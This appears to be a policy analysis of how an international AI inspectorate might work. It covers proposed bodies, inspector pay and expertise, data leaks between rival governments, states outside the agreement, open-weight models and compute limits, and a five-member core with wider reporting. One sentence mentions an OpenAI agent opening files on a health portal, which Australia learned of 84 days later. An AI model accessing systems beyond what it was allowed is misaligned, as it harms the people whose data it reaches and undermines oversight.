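Norway and Finland first proposed the institution that 22 political leaders asked UN members to explore in September 2026. It would help with verification, set standards and convene states when AI systems reach certain capability thresholds, according to Anews' *Norway, Finland propose international body to oversee AI development* (2026). Norway's prime minister compared it to the IAEA. The supporters have not said who would decide whether a model had crossed a threshold. An agency that relied on the developer's own tests would convene states too late if the developer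 were slow or dishonest.

China has proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization. The World Internet Conference's *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance for the Well-being of Humanity* (2025), which Chinese researchers largely drafted, supports a UN-centred system with broad representation. Broad representation is valuable for setting norms but would make it harder to approve an urgent inspection.

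### Who would work as an inspector

A nuclear inspector can count centrifuges without being able to design one. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) argues that an inspector judging an AI system's capabilities, by contrast, has to be about as capable as the people being inspected. The argument applies mainly to tests of models, and much less to counting chips or checking seals.

An inspectorate would struggle to hire people who can do the harder work. Andersson Sundén and colleagues put inspectors' pay at the IAEA and the OPCW at $80,000 to $130,000 a year, while senior engineers at AI companies may earn $500,000 to $3 million. Paying 100 inspectors at the top of the current range would cost $13 million a year. Matching industry pay would cost $50 million to $300 million. Rich governments could easily afford this, but the main difficulty is that an international organisation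 would have to pay a young engineer several times its director's salary.

The supply of technical experts is also small. MIRI estimates that the leading AI companies employ about 5,000 technical researchers, of whom probably only hundreds are critical to the companies' most advanced work. An inspectorate could have ordinary inspectors check equipment and logs, and perhaps 20 specialists examine models. National safety institutes could lend specialists for two or three years.

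The OPCW limits its staff to about seven years of service, which Andersson Sundén and colleagues blame for a loss of expertise. Short terms would do less damage in AI, where knowledge goes out of date faster, but they would send more people back into the job market knowing the secrets of their next employer's rivals. A one- or two-year ban on working for an inspected company or its competitors would help, though good candidates might then demand even higher pay.

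### Leaks between rivals

Each extra government that sees the data adds another place from which it can leak. If each has an independent 1% chance a year of leaking a particular secret, the yearly risk is 2% with two governments and 18% with 20. Governments can also use inspections to spy. In 1999, press reports revealed, and American officials partly confirmed, that the United States had used the UN weapons inspections in Iraq to eavesdrop on Iraqi communications.

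The test-ban organisation can share its data with every member because a seismograph in Norway reveals little about Norwegian industry. Records from inside an AI data centre reveal much more, so an AI inspectorate should use managed access and send members only the agreed answers. But members would then have to trust the inspectors, which Washington and Beijing may refuse to do without seeing the evidence themselves.

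A compromise is to let each party name some of the inspectors. Those inspectors could see the records at the site but take nothing away. MIRI's later agreement similarly forbids inspectors from removing data or storage devices from a training facility.

### Companies between several governments

An American company might run a data centre in the Gulf that engineers in London operate remotely for a Japanese customer. An inspectorate would have to know which government must give inspectors access to the site and which must make the company produce its logs. MIRI's drafts make each state responsible for what happens in its own jurisdiction. That closes an obvious loophole, but three governments could still each blame the other two for a missing record.

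For this to work, companies need some standing. Andersson Sundén and colleagues use the OPCW as their institutional model partly because it has experience with industry. An AI company could have the right to attend an inspection, point out trade secrets, and challenge a disclosure before a small panel within a day or two, but it should not have a vote on whether the inspection happens. A few companies have so much of the relevant expertise that they will shape the technical rules anyway, and a vote would let them block the checks on themselves.

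### Countries that stay outside

An agreement that covers only the leaders gives everyone else a chance to catch up. MIRI estimated in 2025 that if the United States stopped alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If China stopped too, the next country would probably take a couple of years. These are guesses, but they suggest that a two-party agreement could gain useful time but would not last unless other countries joined.

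Both drafts would deny advanced chips to countries that stay out. The earlier one also lets members sabotage or bomb a project that is about to produce superintelligence, after trying gentler measures if there is time. Attaching this clause to an inspection system is dangerous, because a country that expected its declared sites to become targets would have good reason not to declare them, and a false alarm could start a war.

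Taiwan needs a special arrangement. It makes most of the world's AI chips, but many governments don't recognise it as a state and China would object to its signing a treaty. Scher and colleagues cite a precedent in which IAEA inspectors check Taiwan's nuclear sites under a three-way agreement with the United States, even though Taiwan is not a party to the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

### Models that anyone can download

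Inspectors can check a model before its developer publishes the weights. After that, they can no longer control it at a single site, because copies may sit on thousands of private machines in countries that never joined the agreement. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) suggests combining an IAEA-style body with chips that check locally whether they are following agreed rules, with audits when someone disputes the result. This could help with large new installations, but it would not cover chips that people already own.

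The MIRI drafts leave clusters of up to 16 Nvidia H100 chips unmonitored. A 16-chip cluster cost about $500,000 in 2025. At 40% of its theoretical speed, it performs about 6.3 × 10¹⁵ operations a second and would need around six months to do 10²³ operations, the drafts' limit for further training of an existing model. Removing a published model's safeguards can take far less computing than that.

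Better algorithms would make the problem worse. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing needed for a given level of capability falls by two-thirds each year. The 16-chip limit would have to drop to about five chips after one year and below one after three to keep the same protection. Inspectors would then have to deal with laptops and small businesses in nearly every country. MIRI proposes restricting research on better algorithms, which would require inspectors to watch researchers as well as chips. Without such restrictions, an inspectorate could enforce limits only on the largest new models, and only while training them still takes a large data centre.

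### A small core with wider reporting

A workable design might have five core members: the United States, China, and three others that are acceptable to both and either host many AI chips or make essential chip equipment. Any core member could demand an inspection of another. As under the Chemical Weapons Convention, neither the accuser nor the accused would vote, and the inspection would go ahead unless the other three members all objected. A limit of 20 inspections a year, as MIRI proposes, would discourage harassment.

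Inspectors would keep detailed records at the site. The core would receive the agreed answers, and a wider group of perhaps 45 countries would receive the number of inspections, the number of refusals and any new rules for counting training runs. Countries in the wider group would declare their own large data centres and report serious incidents. In October 2026 about 400 scientists, including Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, called for an international body to keep a registry of such incidents and eventually make it public (Report.az, *Scientists call for international body to oversee advanced AI*, 2026).

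For urgent warnings, the five core members could keep ten direct lines among themselves, and all 50 countries could connect to a shared hub. This would take 60 lines, compared with 1,225 to link every pair of countries directly. The hub would forward each warning only to the core members and the affected countries. With this hub, Australia, which waited 84 days to learn that an OpenAI agent had opened files on a health portal, would at least have had a set place to ask.

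One objection is that the United States and China may never agree on three other countries. Washington would want allies, Beijing would want governments that don't depend on Washington, and the countries with the most chip expertise, such as Japan and the Netherlands, are mostly American allies. Even if two of the three always sided with Washington, China would lose few votes on inspections it wants, because one supporter is enough to send the inspectors. China might be hurt more by repeated, pointless inspections of its own sites, which a single hostile member could let through.

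Countries outside the core could reasonably complain that they had accepted duties without power. Accascina (2026), in *UN Approaching AI From Wrong Side*, asks why the assurance that American and British testers obtain from AI companies should not be available to the other 191 states. Inspection statistics would give those states only part of that assurance. The core might also quietly relax the limits for itself while using the agreement to hold back competitors. Giving the wider group a few elected, rotating seats would make this harder to hide, but it would also give more people access to secrets.

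The Trump administration would probably reject even this modest version, because other governments could send inspectors into American data centres over its objections. Members of the wider reporting group, by contrast, could start an incident registry and a shared hub without any right of inspection, and the United States and China could join later.
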